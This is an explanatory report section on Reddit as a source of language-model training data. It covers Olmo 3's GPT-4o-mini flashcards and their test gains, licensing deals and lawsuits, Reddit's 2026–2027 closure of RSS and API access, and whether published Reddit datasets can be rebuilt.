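| Who wrote the text | Reddit users | GPT-4o mini, from users' posts |
| Amount | 80 billion tokens | 21.6 billion tokens, of which 5.9 billion were used |
| Number of documents | 378 million | 370 million, of which 101 million were used |
| Average length | about 210 tokens | about 58 tokens |
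| Stage of training | pretraining | midtraining |

Midtraining is a short stage after pretraining in which a model trains on better or more specialised text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, of which the flashcards made up 5.9%. They were about 0.1% of all the smaller Olmo 3 model's training text, while Reddit made up roughly 3% of Dolma. Olmo 3's pretraining data has no separate Reddit portion, although its web crawl may include some Reddit pages.

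Before using the flashcards, the developers tested them by training two copies of a partly trained model on another 10 billion tokens each. One copy got half flashcards and half web pages, and the other got only web pages. The flashcards raised the average on multiple-choice tests outside science and technology by more than two points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the gain was three points.

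This is much better evidence than there is for most of the cleaning rules described earlier, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Reddit. Training on multiple-choice questions improves scores on multiple-choice tests, whatever the questions are about. The developers also tested questions that Nvidia generated from ordinary web pages, and these raised the same average by 1.9 points. The two results may have different baselines, but they suggest that the format accounts for a good part of the gain.

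Rewriting comments as flashcards removes much of what cleaning would otherwise have to remove, such as usernames, links and swearing. It also removes the commenter's doubts and any replies that disagreed. If the commenter was wrong, the mistake can become the correct option unless GPT-4o mini detects it. A model trained on flashcards also learns almost nothing about how people talk to each other, which was the original reason for using Reddit.

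### What do the closed laboratories disclose?

Companies with closed models disclose very little about their use of Reddit. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives no details of how the company built its training data. Anthropic disclosed a little in an early paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which describes training preference models partly on Reddit comments ranked by score.

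Google and OpenAI signed licences in 2024 that gave them access to Reddit data, but the licences don't show how much of it they train on. A chatbot can also look up a Reddit thread when a user asks a question and quote it without having trained on it, so a citation to Reddit doesn't show that Reddit was in the chatbot's training data.

### From free dumps to licences

Until 2023, anyone could collect posts for free through Reddit's API (application programming interface), which lets programs request data directly. Reddit cut off Pushshift that spring and later let it reopen, but only for subreddit moderators. From July, Reddit charged heavy users of the API 24 cents per 1,000 requests. Thousands of subreddits shut down for a time in protest, mainly because the charges would put popular phone apps out of business.

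For someone building a dataset, the charge was small. A request can return 100 comments, so the 5.6 billion comments in Pushshift's archive up to April 2019 would take 56 million requests and cost about $13,400. The new terms of use mattered far more, because they barred training models on the data without permission.

Licensing Reddit data is expensive. In its 2024 stock market filing, Reddit reported data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Reuters put Google's contract at about $60 million a year. OpenAI announced an agreement with Reddit in May 2024. The contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what the companies may do with posts that users later delete.

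These agreements continue despite the closures planned for 2026 and 2027, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Google's position is less secure, however. Constantin's *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (2026) notes that in July Reddit was considering whether to cut Google off from its content.

### The lawsuits

Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking the data without a licence. It sued Anthropic in a California state court in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied posts to train the chatbot Claude. Reddit's claims are breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass on its computers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition.

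None of these is a copyright claim, perhaps because Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts. Anthropic argued that the case was really about copying and so belonged in federal court under copyright law. The difference matters because "fair use", the defence that has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, applies to copyright claims but not to breach-of-contract claims.

Under US law, copyright displaces a state claim if the material is the kind that copyright covers and the claim protects an equivalent right. Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's content probably met the first condition but that none of its claims against Anthropic met the second. The claims concerned how Anthropic accessed the site, the load on Reddit's servers, privacy promises to users, and alleged false statements. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*,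 reports that she sent the case back to state court in an order signed on 28 March 2026.

The order decides only which court hears the case. As Rijo points out, the passages that read like a verdict, such as the finding that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

In the other main case, in New York, Reddit accuses SerpApi, which sells data from search results, of scraping Reddit content for the AI search company Perplexity. By August 2026 a federal judge had largely refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Reddit's complaint alleges that SerpApi took the posts from Google's results pages, not from Reddit itself. If so, Reddit can't stop this kind of scraping by closing its own interfaces.

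### What Reddit is closing

On 30 September 2026, Reddit announced the end of two free ways to follow the site automatically. One is RSS, a format that sends a site's newest posts to a feed reader. The other is public access to the API. Constantin gives the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for API access |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds end |
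| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts cutting off apps that haven't registered |
| March 2027 | the remaining public API access ends |

Reddit wants developers to move their apps to its own Developer Platform. More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered. Reddit is paying $1,000 for each eligible one that completes the move, from a $1 million fund that covers 1,000 of them, or about 7% of those registered. Moderators who rely on RSS for alerts can get them through the chat service Discord instead, but Reddit told everyone else that "there is no replacement".

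A month later, Reddit announced that it would also make logging in the norm. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that the homepage will stay open to everyone. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* that Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, also wants people who arrive from a search engine to see the post they clicked on without logging in. A scraper might be able to use that exception by imitating such a visitor.

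Reddit's login requirement affects many people, because in the second quarter of 2026 about 60% of its daily visitors (77.7 million) weren't logged in. In Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026), Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, warns that people who read without taking part will be left out of communities. The crawlers that collect general web text for training data don't log in either, so future collections will probably contain much less of Reddit even if nobody filters it out.

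### Is it about scraping or money?

Reddit says it is ending RSS because people now use the feeds for large-scale scraping and automated abuse. Jeff Johnson, a software developer quoted in *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026), doubts this. Reddit had already limited how often programs could request the feeds, and Johnson asks why it didn't just tighten the limits. He also finds it absurd that Reddit is sending its moderators to a competing social network.

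Stricter limits might not have worked, since a scraper can spread its requests over thousands of internet addresses, but they would have inconvenienced ordinary users less. One moderator told Reddit that RSS was the only way to learn of new posts in some subreddits.

Huffman gave three reasons for the login plan: a better experience for users, a stronger advertising business and protection against scraping. The blogger Nick Heer (2026) quotes them in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* and finds only two believable. He argues that Reddit is acting for its shareholders, not out of respect for the people who wrote the posts, whom it won't pay.

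A licence worth tens of millions of dollars a year loses much of its value if a competitor can take the same text for free, so Reddit has a financial reason to stop scrapers even if they do no other harm. Critics can fairly say that the closures also shut out moderators, hobbyists and academics, who would not have bought a licence anyway.

### Can anyone still rebuild the published datasets?

The closures don't affect copies that already exist. The torrent of posts up to December 2022 covers the whole period of the Reddit data used to train DialoGPT, BlenderBot and PLATO-2, and Arctic Shift and the re-upload on Hugging Face include later posts. Researchers were still working from bulk files in August 2026. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Reddit with Moltbook, a similar site for AI agents, describes files in much the same format as Pushshift's.

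How closely someone can rebuild a dataset depends on what its developers published:

- **PolyAI's pairs** can be rebuilt with its public script, though a dump from which people have since had posts removed gives slightly different ones.
- **BlenderBot's data** can only be approximated, because the paper doesn't include its lists of known bots and non-English subreddits.
- **Dolma** is itself public, so nobody needs to rebuild it to train on it.
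- **Olmo 3's flashcards** are hard to recreate even with the prompts, which the developers released. GPT-4o mini can word a question differently each time, and OpenAI could withdraw the model.

The API's closure has a greater effect on datasets that contain only comment identifiers. Some researchers publish these instead of the text, so anyone who uses them has to fetch the comments from Reddit and gets only those that still exist. This respects deletions but requires the API. After March 2027, the identifiers will be useful mainly to people who can look up the comments in an archive, which may still hold deleted ones. The closure therefore pushes researchers away from the method that better respects users' deletions.

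Outside researchers could also lose access to new posts. Under the free limit that Reddit introduced in 2023, a program could make 100 requests a minute. At 100 comments per request, keeping up with five million new comments a day takes about 35 requests a minute, so a volunteer could technically run a complete archive from a single account. Without the API, an archive would have to scrape Reddit's pages, which is slower and risks a lawsuit. If the archives stop, only Reddit and its licensees will have a full record of what is posted there after March 2027, and outside researchers won't be able to measure how much of it was written by AI.
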